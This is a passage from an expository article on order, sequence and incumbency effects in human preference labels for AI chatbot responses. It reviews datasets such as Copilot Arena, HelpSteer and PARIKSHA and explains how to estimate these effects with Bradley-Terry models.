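Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between raters can overstate label quality when the same suggestion has influenced several of them. They also cite earlier work in which people who checked suggestions made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch, whose errors were more random. Collecting more votes would not remove such shared errors. Beck (2025) adds in his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that layout can affect labels even without suggestions. In a hate speech task, splitting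 two questions across two screens changed the labels.

A slider for strength of preference presents a related difficulty, because its starting position may influence the answer. In a roughly comparable question from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, students played a water commissioner deciding how much water a town should receive in a drought, after reading the previous commissioner's allocation. When that allocation rose from 100,000 to 300,000 acre-feet, the students' average rose from 153,000 to 200,000, or by about a quarter as much. A slider's starting position should have less influence, since it doesn't reflect an earlier official's judgment. Starting the slider in the middle would favour a tie, and the collector may be unable to tell a considered tie from an untouched slider.

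### The current model against a random rival

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard in which every comparison includes the incumbent. The company, which supplies training data, runs a chat application where its registered contributors can use models from many companies and switch between them at any time. The application occasionally invites a user to compare two responses, and the user can decline before seeing either.

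One response comes from the model the user has been talking to, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model. The other comes from another model, which the software selects. Both responses appear side by side as they are generated, without the models' names. The user then chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

After the vote, the application reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning response. It also encourages the user to switch to the winning model, without forcing the change. If the vote is a tie, the conversation continues from the in-flow response, so the incumbent is the default for the next turn, even when the user chose a tie to get back to work. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so this rule doesn't directly favor the incumbent in the ranking.

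The choice of rival is only partly random. The software draws pairs of models, favouring those whose win rates are still uncertain, then waits for a user who is talking to one of the two. This keeps GPT-4.1, the most popular model at the time, from making up as large a share of the comparisons as it did of ordinary use.

Scale AI ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry model that has extra terms. In words,

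log-odds that the left model wins = strength of left − strength of right + fixed intercept + in-flow term + style terms.

The intercept can capture a general advantage of one side of the screen, and the in-flow term can capture any advantage of being the current model. These two effects can be separated only if the current model appears on each side in some comparisons. The style terms account for differences in length, formatting and loading time.

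A small incumbency effect could matter in such a ranking. Suppose that being the current model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. Two equally good models are compared many times, and model A is the incumbent in 80 per cent of the comparisons. A's average advantage in log-odds is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, a ranking without the in-flow term would place A about 21 points ahead. In September 2025, the first and second models on the Showdown leaderboard were 19 points apart.

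Scale AI's technical report does not give the size of the in-flow term. Neither does the follow-up paper, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 108,176 prompts from these comparisons. The data could show how far incumbency affects blind votes, but the published results do not show even the direction of the effect.

Users chose their current model, perhaps because it suits their work, so a positive incumbency term could reflect a real match between user and model rather than habit. The incumbent also wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so its next response may fit that history better than another model's. To separate this advantage from the user's habit, a study would need to have each model continue conversations that the other began.

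### Whether familiarity counts as an error

People often come to like things more just from encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Liking tends to rise with repetition and then level off or decline, so a user might enjoy a phrase that a chatbot uses often at first but find it irritating after the hundredth time. The user would then vote for responses containing the phrase early on and against them later, even though the phrase was just as useful as before.

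That instability is a good reason to treat the effect of familiarity as an error. The search experiment gives another reason. A third of the people who tried Bing chose to keep it, while hardly anyone in the group that hadn't tried it wanted it. Their earlier preference for Google had depended partly on not knowing Bing. A rater who marks down an unfamiliar style of answer might likewise vote differently after using it for two weeks.

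However, two-thirds of the people who tried Bing went back to Google when they had to choose again, so most still preferred the incumbent after trying its rival. Familiarity with a tool is also a real benefit if it helps someone find an answer faster or notice a mistake sooner. Coca-Cola's managers treated the results of blind taste tests as customers' true preference, but customers kept buying the old recipe.

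A useful test of a preference is whether it would survive equal experience of both models, but this doesn't settle every case, because experience creates habits as well as correcting beliefs. Allcott and colleagues found that distinguishing habit from corrected beliefs made almost no difference to their predictions of market share, since people who are pleasantly surprised by a product and people who are merely used to it both keep using it. A company deciding whether its present users will accept a new model can also ignore the distinction and count familiarity as part of what they want.

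Training a reward model on the same votes is harder to justify. The reward model would train a new chatbot to suit the habits of today's users, even for people who never used the old one and so get no such benefit from its style.

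## Order effects measured when people compare AI responses

Several research groups have collected data on how people choose between two AI responses. In their data, one position's share of the wins ranges from about half to 86 per cent. The share varies partly because of differences in the raters and the screens they used, and partly because of how the collectors assigned responses to positions. Extra wins for one position are evidence of an order effect only if neither position received better responses.

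### The top suggestion in a code editor

The largest figure comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension shows programmers two completions of whatever they are typing, one above the other, each from a different model. Tab inserts the top one, Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and a user who likes neither can keep typing. Each insertion counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. The software put the completions in random order, and users chose the top one 86 per cent of the time.

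Because the order was random, better models can't have filled the top slot more often. People who chose purely on content would pick the top completion half the time. An 86–14 split therefore means that in at least 72 per cent of votes the user would have chosen whichever completion was on top, assuming they would have voted with either order. In log-odds, δ is about 1.8, which is stronger than the preference for the right-hand stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

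The top completion also had the easier key, Tab, and Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing it by instinct. The median time to accept the top completion was 6 seconds, which they take as a sign that the choice was not automatic, compared with 9 seconds for the bottom one. When the two completions were very similar, people took longer to choose the bottom one but not the top one.

That pattern looks like satisficing. Someone who compares two completions needs more time when they are hard to tell apart, but someone who accepts the top one as good enough, without reading the other, does not. Habit is also possible, since 6 seconds is long enough to read a line or two and press the usual key. Ordinary completion tools show a single suggestion, so the top slot may have worked almost like a default. Swapping the two keys for half of the users would show how much of the 86 per cent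 is due to the key and how much to the position.

These users were also in the middle of writing a program, and voting inserted the code into their file. Paid raters who compare two long answers have a different task, so the 86 per cent figure is a poor forecast for them. It is more relevant to companies that collect labels from clicks people make while doing something else.

Votes like these are hard to predict from the code alone. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used votes from Copilot Arena to test 13 AI judges, models that compare responses in place of a human rater. If position settled 72 per cent of the votes in the sample, a judge that predicted users' preferences perfectly but had no information about the order would match the other 28 per cent and half of the 72, or 64 per cent in all. The best AI judge matched 56 per cent,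 or 68 per cent after the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. Some of the AI judges' apparent errors may therefore come from an order effect in the human votes.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. On a set of 30 examples, the majority of human annotators agreed with the original user 83 per cent of the time, well above 64 per cent. Perhaps the annotators saw the completions in the same order as the user and were swayed by it in the same way, or the 30 examples were unusually clear.

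### Near zero overall, with a tilt in code

HelpSteer3-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset from 2025, is closer to ordinary labelling. Raters gave each pair a score from −3, meaning that response 1 was much better, to 3, meaning that response 2 was. If the two slots did equally well, the average should be about zero. Wang and colleagues report these averages, to which the last column adds the standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move them:

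| Subset | Comparisons | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 0.020 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.010 |

The overall average order effect is very close to zero, but only because the subsets cancel out. Raters of code favoured response 1 by more than six standard errors, while the other three groups leaned slightly towards response 2.

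Wang and colleagues mention raters' habits and an uneven distribution of models between the positions as possible causes of such tilts. Both could apply to code. The code responses were the longest in the dataset, at 2,101 characters on average, so a hurried rater would have saved the most time there by reading only the first response. The responses also came from 17 models of very different sizes, and the same tilt would have appeared if models that were good at code had written slightly more of the first responses than of the second. A habit of clicking on one side is less likely, because Scale AI supplied the raters for both code and general questions, and such a habit should have tilted both subsets in the same direction, unless the programmers it hired for code happened to have the opposite habit.

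How often people chose each slot in *PerSo* (2026) can't be read as an order effect. *PerSo* is a test of social intelligence in which people and AI models choose between two persuaders. The correct answer was in the second slot in most of the examples that people saw, so a careful person with no order bias would still have chosen that slot more often. *PerSo* advises caution about the human figures for this reason.

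*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combines three public datasets of human preferences. The human choices divide evenly between response A and response B, but the researchers assigned those letters at random after people had voted. Although this is a sensible way to prepare data for testing AI judges, it would produce an even split even if every rater had always picked the response on the left, so the split doesn't show whether order affected the raters.

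### HelpSteer2 and its missing explanation

An older NVIDIA dataset shows a clearer imbalance between the two positions. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on the same scale from −3 to 3, then averaged the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded the result. Response 2 was preferred in 41.6 per cent of tasks and response 1 in 36.5 per cent. In the rest, the rounded average was zero.

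Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The dataset has 9,125 comparisons, so response 2 won about 3,800 of them and response 1 about 3,330, a gap of 465. If the two had been equally likely to win, the gap would have had a standard deviation of about 84. The actual gap is 5.5 times that, and chance would produce one that large in fewer than one in ten million such datasets. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, though each rater may have judged many of them.

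Most of the gap comes from weak preferences. Raters judged response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5 per cent of tasks and response 1 in 14.8 per cent, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. Stronger preferences favoured response 2 in 23.1 per cent of tasks and response 1 in 21.7 per cent. An order effect should produce this pattern, because order has the most influence when two responses are close. Wang and colleagues also gave raters no tie option, to stop them from avoiding a choice, so a rater who saw no difference still had to choose a response and may have chosen the one they read last.

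Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be recency, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The concentration in weak preferences doesn't rule out a difference in model strength, since a model that is only slightly better would win mostly by slight preferences.

When raters scored the responses individually, response 2 had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3 per cent of tasks and response 1 in 33.9 per cent, almost the same gap. The second responses may have been better, but the same order effect could also have influenced both the scores and the preferences, because raters had both responses in front of them when they gave the scores, just before they stated a preference.

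Without a record of which model wrote each response, HelpSteer2-Preference supports only an upper estimate of the order effect. Response 2 won 53.3 per cent of the decided comparisons, so if order caused the whole lead, δ would be about −0.13. Stronger models in the first position could have hidden a larger effect, but there is no particular reason to think they did. If a record showed that response 2 still won more often when the same two models swapped positions, stronger models in the second position could not be the reason.

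### Pairs that raters saw both ways round

Swapped duplicates separate the effect of position from the effect of who wrote each response, because each response appears in both slots. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used them in a comparison of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Workers for the data company Karya read a question and two responses without model names on a smartphone, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Each model supplied response A as often as response B. The researchers also repeated 10 per cent of the pairs, about 1,970, with the responses swapped.

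The verdicts were more than 90 per cent consistent, which limits how large an order effect could have been. If 10 per cent of verdicts changed and every change favoured the same slot, that slot would win 55 per cent of the time, a δ of 0.2 if it was the first. If the changes favoured each slot equally, there would be no order effect. The consistency rate alone doesn't determine where the effect falls between these two cases.

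The limit may be too low for other projects. Three people judged each pair in PARIKSHA, and the majority decided. If each rater picks the better response 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three picks it 90 per cent of the time, so majorities contradict themselves less often than individuals do. A tie button also lets raters avoid choosing between close responses, where order would otherwise matter most. Explaining their choices aloud may also have encouraged raters to read carefully, although people can give reasons even for choices they never made.

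In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) hired people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 750 pairs of answers. They counted a comparison as biased if the person chose the answer in the same position in both orders. They report a figure of 20 per cent for humans, which is easy to misread because they call it the "worst performance", apparently meaning the higher of the two positions' shares.

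The 20 per cent for human raters is lower than random picking would produce. In Koo and colleagues' simulation of random picking, the first slot won both times in 24 per cent of comparisons and the second in 25 per cent. The human raters were therefore more consistent than chance, but whether they favoured one slot depends on how often the other slot won both times. They favoured neither if that share was also 20 per cent, but if it was zero, the favoured slot won 60 per cent of all votes.

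Both shares are available for the AI judges. Vicuna, a small model, chose whichever response came first in both orderings in 32 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came last in 17 per cent. Adding half the difference to 50 gives the first slot's share of the votes, 57.5 per cent. The same calculation for the human raters would be more useful than the 20 per cent figure.

### AI judges

Order effects vary widely among AI judges and are not always much larger than among human raters, though people often assume they are. Wang and colleagues, for example, call the tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference small beside the 25 to 75 per cent reported for AI judges in 2023. Some effects reported in 2026 are still very large. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel of AI judges picked the first response 77.8 per cent of the time, and in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order determined between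 8 and 84 per cent of choices across 27 runs, with a median of 40. Some judges favour the second response instead. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time. But the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first slot in both orders in only 15.0 per cent of comparisons and the second in 4.2 per cent. That gives the first slot about 55 per cent of the votes, close to the 53 per cent that response 2 won in HelpSteer2-Preference and far below the 86 per cent for human programmers. As with people, order seems to affect AI judges more when the responses are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was more noticeable between models of similar quality and almost disappeared when one was much better. An AI judge can assess every pair in both orders with no memory of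 its first verdict, whereas a person may remember what they chose.

### What the rater judged before

There is less evidence for sequence effects, and most of it concerns single items. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, a 2024 paper on labelling tweets, Beck, Eckman and co-authors found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw the tweets. This is a sequence effect, although the title calls it an order effect. The result shows that sequence effects occur in labelling as well as in surveys, but they would change a vote between two responses only if the earlier items affected one response more than the other.

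Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how this might happen. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain, changes a rater's state, and that the state changes what the rater rewards. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, the reward depends on the state s as well as on the response:

P(a over b in state s) = σ(r(a, s) − r(b, s)).

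The labels then reflect the average of these probabilities across the raters' states. Suppose rested raters prefer a blunt answer to a soothing one 60 per cent of the time, distressed raters prefer it 30 per cent of the time, and a third of the labels come from distressed raters. The blunt answer wins half the comparisons, so a reward model would score the two answers as equal, although each group prefers one of them.

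Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but present no measurements. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among raters comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Such strain would affect preference labels if the same workers also do preference labelling, or if the responses they compare are upsetting.

The idea is hard to test on existing data. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually lack records of what the rater had seen before, how long they had been working or when they took a break. Timestamps could show that votes changed during the day, but not whether earlier items caused the change.

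### Unsteady ratings

Several of these results depend on how firm people's opinions of AI responses are. The most direct recent evidence on this comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They identified 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

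The 44 cases in which the exchange was identical are more informative, because differences in wording can't explain the gap between the scores. That gap averaged 35 points and reached 90. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and applied different standards on different occasions in 14. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless reading. In one of them, a chatbot that had merely repeated the prompt scored 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The last case involved a political question on which the rater seemed undecided.

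The researchers inferred these explanations from the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. They also kept only cases with differences of 15 points or more, so the 44 cases are good evidence that such lapses happen, but not of how common they are.

Wording similarly affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. Ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

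Order effects can arise more easily when raters' opinions are unsteady. If a rater might score the same reply 50 one time and 100 the next, a small influence could decide their choice between two such replies shown side by side. The response that is easiest to read or click would then have an advantage. The rater's mood or a passing distraction could also decide the choice, but neither favours a particular position. Ghafouri and colleagues list order among the things a consistency check should cover, but their experiments on these datasets tested repetition and wording, not order.

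*Who Judges Matters* calculates how often each of the two causes would make a judge contradict itself when the responses swap places. The paper is about AI judges, but the arithmetic is the same for people. A rater who prefers one response and picks it with probability p each time will give conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. A rater who ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q will do so with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least half. One of the AI judges, Gemma, reversed itself in 78.8 per cent of pairs, far too often for simple noise to explain. If it was following the slot alone, it must have chosen the first response about 88 per cent of the time.

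Human verdicts in PARIKSHA conflicted in less than 10 per cent of duplicate comparisons. Noise alone could explain these conflicts if annotators chose the response they preferred about 95 per cent of the time, but so could a mixture of noise and a small order effect.

| Study of human raters | Design | Size | Direction | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Random order; 11,604 votes on code completions | Top slot won 86% | First | A large effect of position and key combined |
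| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 scored comparisons; models possibly uneven between slots | Average −0.003; −0.128 in code | None overall; first in code | A tilt in code beyond chance, due to order or to better models |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 scored comparisons; models possibly uneven between slots | 41.6% against 36.5% | Second | A tilt beyond chance, due to order or to better models |
| Watts and colleagues | Models balanced between slots; about 1,970 swapped duplicates | Over 90% consistent | Unknown from consistency alone | A favoured slot won at most about 55% |
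| Koo and colleagues | 750 pairs in both orders | Same slot both times in 20% | Unknown from one share alone | Anything from no tilt to a 60–40 split |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | 683 repeated ratings of similar exchanges | 20% differed by 15 points or more | Does not apply | Unsteady opinions, which order could influence |

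## How to estimate an order or incumbency effect from labels

A collector who knows which model wrote each response and which slot it occupied can estimate the order coefficient δ together with the models' strengths. Counting the wins for each slot gives only a rough estimate of δ. Collecting labels for the same pairs in both orders gives a better one, even if the quality of the responses is unknown.

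### A bonus for the first slot

The usual method adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model. If θ is a model's strength on the log-odds scale,

log-odds that the first response wins = θ_first − θ_second + δ.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits this extension to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver and applies a version of it to chess, where White moves first. In 24,888 games from the US Chess Open, White's δ was about 0.18 between players of average strength. Excluding draws, White therefore wins about 54.5 per cent of games between such players.

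Suppose that, in log-odds, model A is 0.5 stronger than model B and the advantage of coming first, δ, is 0.2. A then wins 67 per cent of comparisons when it comes first (0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7) and 57 per cent when it comes second (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3).

A program fits the formula by finding the strengths and δ that make the recorded labels most probable. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, at the best fit, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each model and for the first slot as were recorded. If better models came first more often, their strengths account for part of the first slot's wins and δ accounts for the rest.

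Butler and Whelan write the same model with odds instead of log-odds:

P(first wins) = γπ_first / (γπ_first + π_second), where π = e^θ and γ = e^δ.

Statisticians call this a multiplicative order effect because the bonus multiplies the odds, by 1.22 when δ is 0.2. An additive effect would add a fixed amount to π_first, but the scale of π is arbitrary. Strengths of 1 and 1 describe the same pair as strengths of 10 and 10, yet adding 0.2 to the first strength gives odds of 1.2 to 1 with the smaller numbers and 1.02 to 1 with the larger ones. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, choose the multiplicative form partly because its order effect doesn't depend on the strengths.

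Published coefficients often need converting to δ. For example, Glickman's α is twice δ, and the software by Mattos and Ramos uses the opposite sign, so a positive value favours the second item.

Any logistic regression program can fit the model. Each AI model gets a column that contains 1 if it wrote the first response, −1 if it wrote the second and 0 otherwise, and the regression's constant is δ. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, use columns like these to rank the models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two unnamed chatbots. Their published formula has no constant, which amounts to assuming δ is zero. The free package BradleyTerry2 can estimate the order effect as a home advantage. In the baseball example in CRAN's *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, the home team gets a 1 and the visiting team a 0, and a collector could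 mark the first and second responses the same way.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Many interfaces let the rater declare a tie. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each response, which Butler and Whelan consider workable for ranking. It is less suitable for measuring order effects, because ties pull δ towards zero. Suppose raters compare two equally good models 100 times, and the first response wins 40 times, the second wins 30 times and 30 comparisons are ties. Without the ties, δ is ln(40/30) = 0.29, but counting them as half-wins gives ln(55/45) = 0.20.

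In 1970 Davidson proposed treating a tie as a third outcome. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, combine his model with an order term to analyse 18,576 human judgements about where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Each outcome has a weight, with v = e^θ:

- first response wins: v_first × e^δ
- second response wins: v_second
- tie: ν × √(v_first × v_second × e^δ)

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three, and ν reflects how readily raters declare ties. For two equal responses with δ = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, the first wins 44 per cent of the time, the second wins 36 per cent and 20 per cent are ties. The ratio of 44 to 36 is 1.22, the same as without ties. Dropping the ties and fitting the simpler model therefore gives the same δ on average, if Davidson's model is right.

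A single ν may not suit every pair of models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single ν fitted to the ties on Chatbot Arena gave errors of more than 10 per cent. Letting ν vary between pairs of chatbots made those errors about a hundred times smaller.

Some raters can also say how much better one response is. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) adapts the Bradley-Terry model to such scales. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes one version, in which the rater has an underlying leaning towards one response and reports a grade according to which thresholds that leaning passes. Adding δ shifts every leaning towards the same slot. If that is the first slot, some slight preferences for the second response become slight preferences for the first, and some slight preferences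 for the first become strong ones. The collector can then estimate δ from the grades instead of only from which response won.

### A term for the incumbent

An incumbency effect can enter the formula in the same way:

log-odds that the first response wins = θ_first − θ_second + δ + κx.

Here x is 1 if the first response comes from the rater's current model, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. The incumbency coefficient κ is the advantage, in log-odds, that a response gets from coming from the current model. Scale AI's ranking of chatbots, described earlier, includes a similar term.

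*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where people submit data-analysis tasks and compare two finished reports. The user picks one model, the site adds a rival, and the reports appear in random positions without the models' names. The researchers analysed 2,038 votes from 779 users with regressions that included model strengths, a δ for the first position, and terms for differences such as running time or the number of charts. Adding a variable to mark the report from the user's chosen model would show whether that model had an advantage even when its name was hidden.

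As with Scale AI's term, a positive κ could reflect a good match between user and model instead of habit. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about their terms for length and formatting, since longer answers may win because they are also better in ways the regression doesn't measure. Software can avoid this problem for δ by assigning the slots at random, but the problem remains for κ because nobody assigns people their current model at random in ordinary use.

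### When slot and strength cannot be separated

Suppose that model A always appears first and beats model B 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds of A winning are 0.41, which equals θ_A − θ_B + δ, where θ is a model's strength and δ is the effect of appearing first. A could be 0.41 stronger with no order effect, the models could be equal with a δ of 0.41, or B could be stronger with a larger δ.

Now suppose that A wins 70 per cent of the time when it is first and 50 per cent when it is second. That gives two equations:

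θ_A − θ_B + δ = 0.85
θ_A − θ_B − δ = 0

Half the difference between them gives a δ of 0.42, and half the sum gives A a lead in strength of 0.42.

Fang and colleagues distinguish static features, which an object always has, from dynamic features, which change between comparisons. An object's estimated strength can absorb the effect of any static feature. A model's slot is normally dynamic, but it is static if the model always appears in the same one.

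Even when models appear in both slots, the labels may not be enough to separate an order effect from real differences in strength. If a company compares each new version of its chatbot only with the previous version, and always shows the new one second, every version except the oldest and the newest appears in both slots. But if raters favour the second slot by 0.2, each version will seem 0.2 stronger than the one before, even if nothing has improved. After five releases, the newest version will seem 1.0 stronger than the original. Steady progress with no order effect would produce the same pattern of labels.

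The company could distinguish real progress from a slot effect with one extra comparison, showing the original first and the newest version second. The newest version should win 73 per cent of the time if the progress is real, but 55 per cent if the slot is responsible. Swapping the slots in some of the ordinary comparisons would also work.

The same reasoning applies to κ. If every rater already uses A, the collector can't separate A's strength from its advantage as the incumbent. Some raters who use B, or neither, must compare the same two models, and the incumbent must appear in both slots.

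Estimation can also fail on a small dataset if the first response happens to win every comparison, because a larger δ then always fits better and the program never reaches a finite answer. The remedy is to penalise extreme values, as Sun and colleagues do when they estimate the strengths for their leaderboard, or to use a prior distribution that makes them unlikely, as Mattos and Ramos do.

### From slot totals to δ

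If a dataset doesn't record which model wrote which response, the quickest estimate is the log of the ratio of wins:

δ ≈ ln(wins for the first slot / wins for the second slot).

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the older NVIDIA dataset, annotators preferred the response in the first slot in 36.5 per cent of comparisons and the one in the second slot in 41.6 per cent. The estimate is therefore ln(36.5/41.6) = −0.13, which favours the second slot. If the 9,125 comparisons are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to −0.08. Counting ties as half-wins would shrink the estimate to −0.10.

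That interval covers only chance, not the possible difference in model strength between the two slots.

Combining several raters' verdicts also changes the figure. If each rater picks the second of two equal responses 55 per cent of the time, a majority of three picks it 57.5 per cent of the time. The δ calculated from majority votes would be −0.30, compared with −0.20 for one rater. NVIDIA combined its raters' scores differently, so the exact distortion in HelpSteer2-Preference is unknown. The −0.13 describes the published labels and may not describe a typical rater.

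Pairs of unequal quality have the opposite effect. Suppose that δ is 0.4 in every pair, that half the pairs are evenly matched, and that in the other half the better response would win 95 per cent of the time without an order effect. If responses are assigned to slots at random, the first slot wins 60 per cent of the even pairs but only 52 per cent of the uneven ones, or 56 per cent overall. Converting that share to log-odds gives an estimate of 0.24, little more than half the true value. Including the models' strengths in the regression corrects part of this error, but two models of equal average strength can still give very unequal answers to a particular prompt.

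### Pairs shown in both orders

Swapped duplicates remove differences in quality altogether. Let d be the strength of response A minus that of response B. When A is first, the odds that the first slot wins are e^(d + δ). When B is first, they are e^(−d + δ). If the two choices are independent, the chance that the first slot wins both times, divided by the chance that the second slot does, is the product of these odds:

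P(first both times) / P(second both times) = e^(d + δ) × e^(−d + δ) = e^(2δ).

The quality difference d cancels, so the ratio is the same for a close pair and a lopsided one, and the collector can pool them. If n_FF is the number of pairs in which the first slot won both times and n_SS the number in which the second slot did,

δ = ½ ln(n_FF / n_SS), with standard error ½ √(1/n_FF + 1/n_SS).

Suppose a collector shows 1,000 pairs in both orders. The same response wins both times in 850 pairs, the first slot wins both times in 90, and the second slot wins both times in 60. Then δ is ½ ln(90/60) = 0.20, with a standard error of 0.08. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.37, which corresponds to the first slot winning between 51 and 59 per cent of evenly matched pairs.

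The verdicts in this example are 85 per cent consistent, but many other results would give the same rate:

| First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Consistency | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 85% | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 85% | 0.20 |
| 60 | 90 | 85% | −0.20 |
| 120 | 30 | 85% | 0.69 |

A consistency rate therefore doesn't show whether an order effect exists or which slot it favours. The swap error that Ai and colleagues use for AI judges has the same limitation. It counts every verdict that fails to follow the response when the order changes, but doesn't separate those that favour the first slot from those that favour the second. Anyone who collects duplicates should publish both counts.

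If raters can declare ties, the estimator uses only the pairs that had a winner both times. Under Davidson's model, the quality difference still cancels, and so does the pair's tendency to produce ties.

Longer cycles of comparisons contain the same kind of evidence as a swapped duplicate, which is the shortest possible cycle. Butler and Whelan look for such cycles when they check whether a dataset can give a finite order effect. For example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with the winner in the first slot each time. The strengths cancel around the cycle, leaving only δ. Longer cycles may exist in a dataset with no duplicates, but if the strengths belong to individual responses, all the comparisons in a cycle must come from the same prompt.

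The derivation assumes that a rater's second choice doesn't depend on the first. Some raters may recognise a pair and choose the same response again, which adds to neither count. If they recognise pairs equally often whichever slot they chose the first time, this makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Raters who remember which side they clicked and click it again bias the estimate towards zero.

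### How many labels it takes

Suppose a collector assigns slots at random and wants to know whether the first slot wins more or fewer than half of the comparisons. The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| True share for the favoured slot | Size of δ in even pairs | Comparisons needed |
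|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 3,100 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |

These numbers are roughly 1.96 divided by the square of the share's distance from a half. For 52.5 per cent, that is 1.96 / 0.025², or about 3,100. Halving the effect quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

If the pairs are uneven, the same δ shifts the first slot's share of votes less and is harder to detect. Suppose that δ is 0.10 and the same slot wins both times in 15 per cent of swapped duplicates. The first slot then wins only about 50.7 per cent of all votes. Detecting that would take about 35,000 labels with single comparisons, but about 10,500 labels (5,300 pairs) with swapped duplicates. If all the pairs are perfectly even, the two methods need the same number of labels.

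PARIKSHA, which compared models in Indian languages, had about 1,970 duplicates, and fewer than a tenth gave conflicting verdicts. Even if each conflict favoured one slot or the other and the paper reported the count for each slot, the standard error of δ would be at least 0.07. An effect smaller than about 0.2 could easily go undetected.

All these calculations treat the labels as independent, but Cattelan points out that judgements by the same person usually aren't. With m labels per rater and a correlation of ρ between them, the collector needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many labels. If each rater supplies 200 labels and ρ is only 0.01, the collector needs about 9,300 labels instead of 3,100.

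The same dependence makes ordinary standard errors too small. Sun and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly drawing random samples of comparisons from their data and refitting the model. Their users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so dependence probably matters little. With paid raters who supply hundreds of labels each, it is safer to sample raters instead of comparisons and keep all of each rater's labels together.

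### When one δ is not enough

A single δ is an average, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose half the raters have a δ of 1 and the other half have a δ of −1. In evenly matched pairs, each rater would pick the same slot both times in 61 per cent of swapped duplicates, but n_FF and n_SS would be about equal and the pooled estimate would be close to zero. The 61 per cent is one clue to the hidden effects, because random choices between equal responses would produce the same slot only half the time.

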